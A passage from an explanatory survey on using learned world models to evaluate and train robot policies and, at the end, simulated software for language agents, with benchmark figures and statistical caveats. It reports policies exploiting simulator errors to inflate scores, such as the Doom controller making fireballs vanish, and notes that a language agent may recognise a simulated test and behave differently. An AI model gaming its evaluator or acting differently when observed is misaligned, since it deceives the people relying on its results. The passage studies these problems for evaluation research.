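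Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, with a strong linear correlation between simulated and real success rates, but its rates were too low. A real success rate near one half, measured over 80 attempts, is typically off by 5 or 6 points by chance, so the real trials can't establish the true order of versions whose rates are closer than that.

The team then tested whether the simulator could predict the effect of changing a scene. An image editor altered the overhead camera image by adding a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. A separate version of Veo, trained to produce four camera views from one, generated the other views. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table as closely as it could, and ran five versions of the policy in both the simulator and the real scenes.

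For the strongest version, in both simulation and reality, soft toys reduced performance the least, a changed background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86. Predictions of how the five versions compared were good for cloths and toys. With unfamiliar objects, every version did badly, so there were few differences to predict, and the videos were more useful than the scores. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a banana, a familiar object. The team found that mistakes of this kind caused a large share of the failures.

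The evaluation was limited by its eight-second episodes and its reliance on human scoring. The team also reports that the model still had difficulty simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

### Hits without misses

In the search for unsafe behaviour described earlier, the team paired each hazardous scene with a request and had a language model discard unsuitable ones. The team excluded obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on a laptop, because a filter can reject those without running the policy. In the remaining scenes, the danger depends on how the robot moves. When asked to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. It also closed a laptop on request while a pair of scissors lay on the keyboard.

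The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way, which confirms that the policy has those faults. But the team didn't report real trials of scenes in which the simulated robot had behaved safely, so these results don't show how many faults the simulator missed.

The number of missed dangers can be large. If the real robot would do something dangerous in 100 of 1,000 hazardous scenes, a simulator that flags 30 of those and nothing else will have every warning confirmed but miss 70 per cent of the dangers. To estimate the misses, a team would have to draw scenes at random from the 970 that the simulator passed and run them with props. About 7 per cent of those scenes are dangerous, so 100 trials would probably turn up several. For a rarer danger, the number of trials needed can be calculated from the rule of three, and it soon becomes impractical.

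### WorldGym, and a ranking that reversed

WorldGym, a test suite by Quevedo and colleagues, needs no new real trials because it uses success rates that the developers of the robot policy OpenVLA had already published. It covers 17 tasks with ten starting images each. A policy acts inside the world model for 40 frames, and a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, judges from three of the frames whether the task succeeded. Individual simulated runs are not paired with real ones, so an evaluator can only compare success rates.

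In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) used WorldGym to compare five world models that compress images differently. All five are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Fewer steps take less computation but give a rougher result. Three robot policies acted in each world model, first with ten steps per prediction and then with two. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success rates over all 51 combinations of policy and task.

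| How the developers trained the image compression | Ten steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Only to reproduce images (three models) | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Also to reveal which action the robot took | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Also to make the next image easy to predict | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With two steps, the first three models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. The other two kept the real order. Checking each policy separately would not have exposed the error, because within each policy the correlation across tasks changed by at most 0.14 in the first three models. Their results still separated easy tasks from hard ones about as well as before.

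The test involved three policies and one training run of each world model, so it can't show how common such reversals are. But it shows that a validation result applies to a simulator only with the settings used in the validation. If a team validates a simulator with ten steps and then switches to two for its large evaluations, the validation doesn't cover those evaluations.

The judge can distort results too. Scardecchia and Yang tested theirs, Claude Opus 5.5, on 48 videos of real attempts. It recognised all 24 successes but also marked 6 of the 24 failures as successes. If it did the same with a quarter of the failures in generated videos, a policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would score 70 per cent, and one that succeeds 20 per cent of the time would score 40 per cent. The better policy would still rank first, but the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 30.

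### What makes a video model a good evaluator

*GigaWorld-1*, published in July 2026, investigates which properties of a video model matter for judging policies. Its benchmark, WMBench, contains 2,989 recorded runs of eight tasks, about half by human operators and half by policies. More than 100 teams entered world models in a public competition based on the benchmark, and the organisers collected 324,000 generated segments from the entries. A complete attempt takes 20 to 30 segments, so these amount to roughly 11,000 to 16,000 attempts.

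People compared each simulated attempt with the real run and gave it 0 to 3 points. An attempt with the wrong outcome could earn at most 1 point. One with the right outcome earned 2, or 3 if the video was also accurate and free of distortions.

The paper concludes that a good evaluator has to follow the robot's actions faithfully over a long run, which matters more than short-term visual realism. Its 40-second comparison of video models supports the point about length. During the first eight seconds, Stable Video Diffusion matched the real video slightly better than Nvidia's Cosmos, but during the last eight, Stable Video Diffusion's squared pixel error was roughly four times that of Cosmos.

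How closely the simulated arm followed the real arm's path also depended on how the model received actions. This matters because a model that hardly responds to actions can't be used to tell good policies from bad ones, however realistic its video looks. The team compared several methods on one small video model, using a score where higher is better. The model scored 0.158 with no information about actions and 0.162 when it received them through cross-attention, a common way of feeding a second input into a network. The score rose to 0.353 when the team instead drew the planned arm positions as an image lined up with the video.

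One of the paper's results fits this conclusion poorly. Among the groups of automatic measures, visual fidelity had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.78, compared with 0.71 for geometry. This may be partly because the human scores also depend on how good the video looks. A model that fails to keep a scene consistent also tends to produce ugly pictures, so visual quality over a whole attempt may partly reflect consistency. The evidence against judging a model by short clips is therefore stronger than the evidence against judging it by its pictures at all.

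Some visual measures were misleading. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with the human scores, because a model can keep the background perfectly stable by showing a still picture whatever actions it is given. A developer who selected models on that measure would tend to choose poor evaluators.

### Failures that turn into successes

Success rates in Veo were too low, but many simulators show a policy succeeding when it would really fail. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, attribute this to the shortage of failures in the training data, as *GroundedDream* did. They add that a small error at the moment of contact can be enough to steer the video towards the successful outcome common in that data.

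Their remedy is to let a robot play. A vision-language model generates a task from an image of the table, and a policy attempts it. The instructions vary in wording, and unfamiliar wording makes the policy behave erratically, which produces many slips and collisions. The robot can run unsupervised for up to eight hours.

The team then trained one world model on six hours of demonstrations and another on six hours of play. The measured visual difference from real video was lower for the model trained on play, by about 2 per cent on successful grasps and about a sixth on missed grasps. Six hours of play directed by people gave roughly two thirds of the improvement on missed grasps, so the variety of the data seems to matter more than who collected it. These figures compare images and don't count false successes, but they fit the explanation. Yin and colleagues also report that play data improved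 failure prediction and policy evaluation by up to 40 per cent.

*DreamTrue* does count false successes. In the test of two video models described earlier, people judged the videos of 240 replayed runs, of which 96 had succeeded and 144 had failed.

| | Failures shown as successes | Successes shown as failures | Runs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 of 144 | 13 of 96 | 201 of 240 |
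| DreamTrue | 12 of 144 | 11 of 96 | 217 of 240 |

DreamTrue gets about one run in ten wrong, but its overall bias is small because 12 errors go in one direction and 11 in the other. Ctrl-World's errors cancel less well, and they favour weak policies. A straight line fitted to its results would give a simulated success rate of about 9 per cent for a policy that always fails in reality, and about 100 per cent for one that always succeeds.

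The developers reduced false successes without recording new robot data. They altered the end of recorded arm movements so that the gripper might miss, and had the model generate videos of the altered movements. No real videos of these movements exist, but some errors are visible without one, such as an object that rises with a gripper that never closed on it. The developers trained a second model on people's labels of such defects and used its scores to train the video model further. In 160 test cases with altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48 to 6 per cent.

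This training can only remove errors that are visible in the video. The paper acknowledges that if the camera's view is blocked, the method may reward a video that looks right but is physically wrong. The 240 runs were open-loop tests against a simulator, so they don't show how the false successes would affect a policy that reacts to them, or how either model compares with a real robot.

### WorldFailBench: when, why and where a policy fails

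A simulator can match a policy's real success rate and still misrepresent how the policy fails. Suppose a policy fails in 40 per cent of real attempts, dropping the cup in three quarters of those failures and picking up the wrong object in the rest. A simulator that reverses these proportions gives the right success rate, but it would lead developers to work on the policy's understanding of instructions when the main problem is its grip.

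Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) test for this in *WorldFailBench*. They ran policies in two conventional simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, and on a real humanoid robot, the G1, with 50 attempts for each pairing of policy and task. They then further trained up to seven video world models on recordings from each setting and ran the same policies in them from matching starts. Experts labelled each failed attempt, both in the original settings and in the world models.

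The benchmark has three parts:

- **Failure reason.** A planning failure means that the robot chose the wrong object, the wrong step or the wrong order. An execution failure means that it tried to do the right thing and botched it, for instance by dropping the cup. The evaluator compares how often each kind occurs.
- **Failure stage.** Experts divide each task into steps, such as reaching, grasping, moving and placing, and mark the earliest step at which the attempt was lost.
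- **Failure boundary.** The evaluator finds two similar scenes in which the policy's success rate differs sharply, and checks whether the world model reproduces the difference.

The most complete results are for RoboTwin, with 20 tasks and five policies. The team also reran the policies in RoboTwin itself and scored the second set of runs against the first to see how much disagreement chance alone produces.

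| Measure | Seven world models | RoboTwin rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Error in the frequency of planning and execution failures | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Correlation of failure stages across policies | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Direction of change correct at a boundary | 26 to 76% | 95 to 100% |

Four of the seven models were poor at telling good policies from bad ones, with correlations below 0.05 for success rates. The best model, DW05, had a correlation of 0.60 for success rates but only 0.05 for failure stages, where it was hardly better than the others. A developer who checked only success rates would have missed this weakness.

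In a task that involves sorting blocks by size, a world model called DreamDojo got the stage of failure wrong. A policy called FastWAM failed while grasping the small block in 66 per cent of attempts in RoboTwin, but in 6 per cent in DreamDojo. It failed while placing a block in 16 per cent of attempts in RoboTwin and 46 per cent in DreamDojo. All five policies showed the same shift from grasping to placing.

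For the boundary test, Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in small steps, running the policy ten times at each step. They kept each pair of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. Some of these differences could have been due to chance, so the team settled on a list of 60 pairs and then measured every success rate again with new runs.

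The seven models made 420 predictions across the 60 pairs, and 400 of them (95.2 per cent) understated the size of the change. In one pair, a policy had to handle a bottle turned by either 60 or 80 degrees. In RoboTwin, its success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. Four world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points.

Part of this result follows from how the team chose the pairs. Selecting cases for their extreme outcomes favours a simulator that exaggerates every change, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. The test also can't detect a simulator that predicts boundaries where none exist. If the true change is from 100 per cent to zero, a prediction can't overstate it. But selection doesn't explain why the models so often got the direction wrong, or why reruns of RoboTwin reproduced the changes almost exactly.

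Understating changes is a serious fault in a simulator used for safety work, because someone testing how far a bottle can turn before the robot drops it would conclude that the policy copes with changes much better than it does.

In LIBERO, the models got the direction right in at most 18 per cent of cases, largely because some predicted failure almost everywhere. Turning a book from 40 to 50 degrees lowered one policy's success rate from 100 to 70 per cent in LIBERO, but three world models predicted zero for both angles. These models therefore underestimated success, as Veo did, and whether a simulator is biased towards success or failure has to be measured for each simulator and setting.

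Almost all of these numbers describe agreement with a conventional simulator. The tests on the real robot covered two tasks, sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes, with four versions of a policy for each and no boundary test. The average error in the frequency of planning and execution failures was 9 to 24 points, depending on the model. The model with the smallest errors for sweeping didn't have the smallest errors for clothes. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the real trials, so it isn't clear how much of the error is due to chance.

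### Few policies, wide margins

A correlation between success rates has one data point per policy, however many times each policy runs. Suppose a study of eight policies finds a correlation of 0.9. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.53 to 0.98 under the standard approximation, which assumes that the points come from bell-shaped distributions. For Veo's correlation of 0.86 across kinds of edited scene, the interval would run from about −0.6 to almost 1 if the correlation was calculated from only four points, one for each kind.

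With three policies, the approximation gives no interval. If real and simulated scores were unrelated, three policies would still produce a correlation of 0.86 or more about one time in six. The invented example with policies A, B and C therefore provides little evidence that the simulator works. Pooling tasks, as WorldGym does, provides more data points, but some of the agreement then comes from the simulator distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing a policy.

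Testing more policies would narrow these margins, but versions saved from a single training run resemble one another and may share the same faults. A good correlation between their simulated and real results is therefore weak evidence that the simulator can predict how a policy of a different design will perform.

A team that needs one policy's success rate can avoid the problem by using real trials to correct simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues develop this approach in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, mentioned in the section on theory. In its simplest form, the team runs the policy in $N$ simulated scenes and also collects $n$ paired trials, with real outcomes $y_i$ and simulated outcomes $\hat{y}_i$. It then weights the simulator's contribution by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

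$$\text{estimate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\hat{y}'_k-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{y}_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}'_k$ is the outcome of simulated run $k$. The first term is the success rate in the real trials. The bracket compares the simulator's success rate over many scenes with its rate in the paired scenes, which shows whether the paired scenes happened to be easy or hard. If the simulator's success rate is always 20 points too low, the error cancels inside the bracket and doesn't affect the estimate. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the correction described earlier, and setting $\lambda=0$ leaves only the result of the real trials.

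A hypothetical policy succeeds in 68 of 100 real trials and in 50 of the matching simulated trials. Both trials succeed in 48 pairs, only the real trial in 20, and only the simulated trial in 2. The policy also succeeds in 52 per cent of 1,000 further simulated trials.

| Method | Estimate | 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 52% | ±3 points |
| Real trials only | 68% | ±9 points |
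| Both, $\lambda=1$ | 70% | ±9 points |
| Both, $\lambda=0.5$ | 69% | ±7.5 points |

Simulation alone gives the narrowest margin of error but the least accurate estimate. Giving full weight to the simulator's differences between scenes barely narrows the margin, because simulation and reality disagree in 22 out of 100 pairs. Giving the simulator half weight narrows it to what about 150 real trials would provide. *GigaWorld-1* cites a large real-robot evaluation in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of people's time. At that pace, the 50 trials saved would have taken two hours.

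The correction works only if the team draws the paired scenes at random from the same range as the simulated ones. If it pairs only tidy tables because they are quicker to set up, the correction gives no information about cluttered ones. The team should also choose $\lambda$ from other data, or use a method that accounts for choosing it from the same trials, because picking the value that gives the narrowest margin makes the result look more certain than it is.

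The correction also applies only to the policy it was measured on. A simulator's score may be 18 points too low for a policy that grasps cups by the handle and 5 points too high for one that grasps them by the rim, so comparing the two requires paired trials of both. A policy that the team trains further inside the simulator also needs new paired trials.

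## Training inside a simulator and the exploitation of its errors

Paired trials measure a simulator's error on existing policies. Training produces a new policy and selects it for scoring well in the simulator, whether the score comes from good behaviour or a simulator error.

Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score is enough to inflate that score. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies all succeed in 60 per cent of real attempts, and the simulator's errors on them follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best simulated score will then be about 76 per cent. A developer who had checked ten of the candidates at random would expect an error of about 5 points, but the error on the winner is about 16. Training can inflate the score further because it isn't limited to a fixed list of policies. It keeps changing the policy to raise its simulated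 score, which can lead to situations the recordings don't cover, where the simulator's errors are larger.

### Fireballs that never formed

The best-known case comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*, which shares its title with the 2026 survey mentioned earlier. They used a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

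Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of an agent moving at random. They trained a model on these runs to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model, using an evolutionary method that tries many variations and builds on the ones that survive longest.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing at all during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither method works in the real game. The controller also received the model's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

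Their remedy was to add randomness. The model predicts a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely its samples vary. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
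| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moves at random scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. Randomness in the model helps because a trick that depends on the model's exact response stops working reliably, while dodging still works. Too much randomness makes the model too hard to learn in. At 1.30, the real score fell by about a third from its peak, although the results varied less from run to run.

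The correlation between the two columns is −0.91, and a developer who kept the controller with the highest simulated score would have kept the worst of the five. Exploitation explains only part of this. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the controller had no fireballs to dodge and could score well without exploiting the model. Ha and Schmidhuber also could not have identified 1.15 as the best setting from the simulated scores. They found it by running each controller 100 times in the real game.

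### Short runs from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, limited how far a policy can stray inside the model. Their method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), repeats a cycle:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and save what happens.
2. Train several networks on all the real data collected so far.
3. Pick saved real states at random, and run the policy from each one for a few steps in the model, with a randomly chosen network making each prediction.
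4. Improve the policy using these short simulated runs, and start again.

A full run of their tasks lasts 1,000 steps, but a simulated run of five steps can accumulate only five steps of error. On Hopper, a one-legged figure that learns to hop, the best results came from lengthening the simulated runs from 1 step to 15 as training went on. Runs of a single step kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged figure called Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. (The "real" environment here, and in the tests of MOPO and MOReL below, was a conventional physics simulator.)

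Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation directly, by comparing the trained Hopper policy's rewards in the model with its rewards in the real environment. The two were highly correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real reward. However, under their worst-case bound, taken literally, the best length for simulated runs was zero, which means not using the model. They justified using the model by measuring how its error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the model had more training data.

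Short runs also have a weakness, because most of the task lies beyond the end of each run and the method needs a separate estimate of the reward that will follow. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) cites work by Sims and colleagues showing that cutting runs short can lead to inflated estimates and make performance collapse even when the model is exact.

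### Penalties and early stops

MBPO needs a policy that can keep running in the real environment. If that is too dangerous or expensive, the developer has only a fixed log, and no new data will correct the model's mistakes. For this case, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a)=\hat{r}(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

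Suppose a policy can grasp a cup by the handle or by the rim, and the recordings contain many handle grasps but few rim grasps:

| | Handle | Rim |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty $u$ | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Score with $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.825 | 0.80 |

Training favours the rim without the penalty, but switches to the handle once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4, where the rim's 0.10 advantage equals $\lambda$ times the 0.25 difference in uncertainty. This switch prevents a bad mistake if rim grasps really work 60 per cent of the time, but lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points if they really work 95 per cent of the time. If all the networks are wrong about rims in the same way, so that $u$ is 0.05 for both grasps, no value of $\lambda$ will change the choice.

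In theory, if the uncertainty estimate $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised score can't exceed its real performance, even if the policy exploits the model's errors. This guarantee is hard to apply. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the theoretical value of $\lambda$ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would cancel almost all the reward a step can earn. In practice, nobody has an estimate guaranteed never to fall below the true error, so Yu, Thomas and colleagues use the uncertainty predicted by the networks and choose $\lambda$ by tuning.

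They compared this with MBPO, which has no penalty, on 12 sets of recordings. The penalised version scored higher on 11, though several of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. The benefit was greatest on a task that required new behaviour. The method had to train a policy to run at an angle of 30 degrees, using recordings of Ant learning to run straight ahead. The policy scored 2,531 with the penalty, more than the best recorded run, and 14 without it. On the remaining set, which contained many expert Hopper runs, the penalty cut the score from 56 to 24 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Imitating the recorded actions scored 112.

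*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses the stricter rule described earlier, ending a simulated run with a low reward when its networks disagree too much. Yu, Thomas and colleagues point out that this rule prevents the policy from taking a brief risk and then returning to familiar states.

Without this safeguard, policies that had been doing well could get worse quickly after a few hundred updates in three of the four tasks. With it, learning was stable, and the score in the model never rose far above the real one. On the same 12 sets of recordings, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37, although MOPO did better on all four half-cheetah sets. MOReL still depends heavily on the data. When Kidambi and colleagues replaced recordings of a partly trained Ant policy with recordings of random movement, the score fell from 3,663 to 1,001.

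*MOPO*'s penalty was first used on simulated figures. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version of it to real robots.

### Going back for fresh data

New real data can correct errors that no uncertainty estimate flags. A policy that relies on the simulator's sticky cups will soon drop real ones, and recordings of those drops provide the data that the simulator's training set lacked. Running such a policy on real cups is therefore an efficient way to find the simulator's errors.

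For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between real runs and retraining, though their own tasks needed only one round. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) does this with a video simulator for robots, on the grounds that an improved policy makes different mistakes, which test the simulator in ways the original data didn't. *WoVR* (2026) describes a grasp that succeeds in the simulator but fails on the real arm. According to the summary in *HaWMPO* (2026), *WoVR* also updates the simulator as the policy changes.

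Each round corrects only the errors that the last policy revealed, and the next policy may exploit others. Rare errors may not appear in the new data. If a policy breaks a glass once in 1,000 grasps, 100 real runs of one grasp each have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a breakage. The real runs also carry some risk, because the policy was trained in a simulator with known faults.

### Why recordings couldn't show which model to use

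A less demanding safeguard would be to judge each version of a simulator from recordings alone and train only in a good one. Smolyanskiy and Shock tested this on LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. They trained world models on 872 landings flown by people and saved 100 versions, or checkpoints, of each model during training. They scored each checkpoint by having a planner fly 20 landings in the actual game, using the checkpoint to compare possible actions 25 steps ahead.

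In the main run, the average score rose to 153 and then collapsed, while the model's prediction error on held-out recordings kept falling. This is another example of objective mismatch, but the collapse was also unpredictable. Of eight runs with the same code and different random seeds, five collapsed. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another.

Earlier versions of the paper reported that a new measure, computed without playing the game, could identify good checkpoints. The latest version withdraws the claim, which rested on a single training run. Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 candidate predictors (27 measures, each summarised in four ways), and chance could explain even the best result. The strongest predictor had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome across the original runs, but −0.17 and −0.09 with two measures of the outcome in 12 new runs. The original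 screen had only 17 runs, so it could have missed a moderately good predictor.

They suggest that such measures may be unable to detect the problem in principle, because the measures test a model on recorded states or on short runs from those states, whereas the collapse happens over hundreds of steps of the planner's own actions. However, it isn't clear that the planner was exploiting the model. In most of the collapsing runs, the model's predictions were no more optimistic than in the healthy ones. The exception was the most severe collapse, in which the predicted reward near the ground doubled while the real reward fell.

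Smolyanskiy and Shock also trained a policy inside one of the better checkpoints. On 100 new landings it averaged 189.5, against 183.7 for a policy trained in the actual game with 65 times as much data, a difference well within chance. That data comparison leaves out the 2,000 test landings used to find the checkpoint, more than twice as many as the training data contained. The simulator-trained policy had 5 catastrophic landings and the game-trained policy had 1. If the two were equally safe, a gap that wide would still occur about one time in five, so the result justifies more tests but isn't evidence of danger. The simulator-trained policy had averaged 217 on the landings used to choose it from 20 versions, so selection alone had added 28 points.

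### Gains on real robots

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* puts much less pressure on the simulator. People operated a simulated arm with a hand-held device or a keyboard, and policies learned to imitate the recordings. The team trained each policy on 100 demonstrations, either all simulated or all real, and these are the average scores:

| Policy | Simulated demonstrations | Real demonstrations |
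|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

For Diffusion Policy and ACT, simulated and real data gave comparable results. π0.5 did better with real data. The team ran only ten real trials for each task and mixture of data, so differences of several points could be due to chance. The simulator also had an advantage in this comparison because it had already learned from about 600 real episodes per task. The policies copied people instead of searching for a high score, so the good results are weak evidence of how reliable the simulator would be under optimisation. Even with copying, a person could adapt to the simulator's sticky cups without noticing, and the policy would learn the same habit.

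*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much a simulator's errors can matter when a policy optimises against it. The researchers tested Prophet, a video simulator for training robot policies. From one starting state, they gave it five different actions, including the recorded movement, the same movement halved, and holding still, and compared the predicted outcomes with those in a conventional simulator. Prophet moved the arm by about the right amount, but it could show an object behaving as it should have under a different action. A policy trained on such predictions can earn reward for the wrong movement. Scores for candidate actions based on Prophet's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the true outcomes.

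The repair adds a small set of parameters, 0.06 per cent of the model's total, to the part that receives the actions. Zhou and colleagues trained it on the differences between outcomes of actions taken from the same state. Prophet generates a video by removing noise in six steps. The repair is active only in the first four, where the outcome takes shape, and is off for the last two to keep the picture sharp. With the repair, the rank correlation rose to 0.36. In four tests in which a planner used Prophet to choose among a policy's proposed actions, planning with the original version did slightly worse than the policy alone, and planning with the repaired version did better than both.

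They then trained robot policies in the original and repaired simulators, with the same starting policy, reward and amount of training. Each policy made 50 real attempts in each of four scenes. The two policies faced the same object placements in random order, and the operator didn't know which one was running. Overall success rose from 46.0 per cent with the original simulator to 76.5 per cent with the repaired one. It rose from 14 to 62 per cent in a two-step task with a cup and a banana, and from 70 to 86 per cent in placing a pot on a stove.

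The 30.5-point gain, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 9 points, is strong evidence that the repair made the simulator more useful for these tasks. It doesn't show how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training, and in LunarLander results varied a great deal between training runs. The trials also left out the starting policy, so it isn't clear whether training in the original simulator had helped or harmed it.

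### Success with unsafe habits

A policy can succeed more often in the real world and still have learned unsafe habits. In Zhou and colleagues' trials, the lemon had to end up in the bowl with the gripper open. An attempt failed if the robot ran out of time, touched a person or needed an emergency stop. A policy that swung the arm too fast or squeezed the lemon too hard would still have succeeded.

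Training in a video simulator could encourage such habits, because video doesn't show force. If simulated glasses never crack, squeezing harder isn't penalised and may prevent some drops. It may do the same on the real arm, in which case the success rate and the danger would rise together. Even if a team watched for dangerous movements and saw none in 200 real trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent by the rule of three, and that limit would apply only to conditions like those in the trials.

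### Retesting the simulator on the trained policy

Testing the simulator again after training, on the behaviour of the policy it produced, checks for this risk. Suppose the starting policy succeeded in 62 per cent of simulated attempts and 60 per cent of real ones, and the trained policy succeeds in 90 and 72 per cent. The policy has improved, but 16 of the 28 points it gained in the simulator didn't carry over to real attempts. With 100 real trials of the new policy, its real success rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the 18-point gap is enough to show that the simulator now overestimates its success rate.

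Janner et al. and Kidambi et al. made this kind of comparison on their simulated figures, but it is still rare for robots. The survey that the L0–L7 ladder comes from found almost no work that measured the gap for an optimised policy.

The team should choose the starting scenes at random and keep them separate from those it used to select the policy. It can then replay the recorded real actions in the simulator to see where the simulated and real runs start to differ, for example when the gripper closes. The team should also measure things the success rate doesn't capture, such as grip force and speed near people, and compare the new policy with the old one. To look for exploits, it can try the highest-scoring simulated runs on the real arm, with props in place of anything fragile. It should exclude those runs from its estimate of the success rate because it didn't choose them at random.

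If the retest reveals a fault and the team retrains both the simulator and the policy, the new policy needs its own retest.

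## Simulated software, users and test scenarios for language agents

A language agent exchanges text with software and people, so another language model can simulate them. The model can simulate a database by reading the stored records and the agent's request, then writing the reply and any changes to the records. It can simulate a website by writing the page that the agent's click would open, or a customer by following a short brief, such as returning a lamp and getting the refund on a gift card. A simulated workplace combines these roles, with email, calendars, files and colleagues.

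Simulated software is easier to check than simulated video in one respect, because it has an exact right answer. After a simulated transfer of 50 pounds, for example, a tester can check the account balance by running the same transfer in the real program. A simulated customer's behaviour has no single right answer, since two people with the same brief will word it differently and lose patience at different points. A tester therefore has to compare many simulated conversations with many real ones. Unlike a robot arm, a language agent may also recognise the simulation as a test and behave differently because of it.

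### Software with an answer key

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models simulate software. It used 400 cases from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. In each case, the model receives all the stored data, the agent's request and the program code that handles such requests. It must write the program's reply and list every change to the data. A script applies those changes and compares the result with what the real program produced. The reply counts as correct only if it matches exactly, and the stored data, or state, only if every field matches.

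The team tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They later repeated the test on a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes. The table gives the range across all seven.

| Changes the request should cause | State right, 400 cases | State right, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
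| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

Over the original 400 cases, the models got 33 to 42 per cent of the states right. A quarter of those cases involve no change, so a simulator that always predicted no change would score 25 per cent. The models beat this baseline, known in weather forecasting as persistence, by 8 to 17 percentage points, which is less than their near-perfect scores in the first row might suggest. When the state had to change, they were right in 10 to 23 per cent of cases.

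The number of changes is only a rough guide to difficulty. One request blocked ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, and the models handled it well because all ten changes followed the same pattern. A request to check a one-time login code caused only five changes, but they were of different kinds, spread across three parts of the data, and none of the seven models got them all right. Qwen3.5 came closest. It found all five fields but wrote a verification time 34 seconds later than the real one.

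No model could have known that time, because the program reads it from the clock. Values of this kind appear in about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes, so the test is partly unfair. But they don't explain the overall result, because GPT-5.4 still gets about three quarters of the remaining cases wrong when its failures of this kind are left out. An error of 34 seconds is harmless in a test of whether the agent asks for the code, but it matters in a test of whether the agent notices that a code has expired.

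Letting the models reason before answering helped little, raising the range of scores on cases with changes to between 19 and 25 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 accounted for most of the improvement among the lowest scorers, going from 10 to 19 per cent, while GPT-5.4 did not improve. All seven models now have successors, which may do better.

Some errors occurred because models applied common sense instead of following the code. In one case, an agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings. Three models rejected them for having invalid latitudes, although 38.75 degrees is a valid latitude. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. The program contains neither rule. An agent tested in such a simulator would appear to have failed a task it had done correctly.

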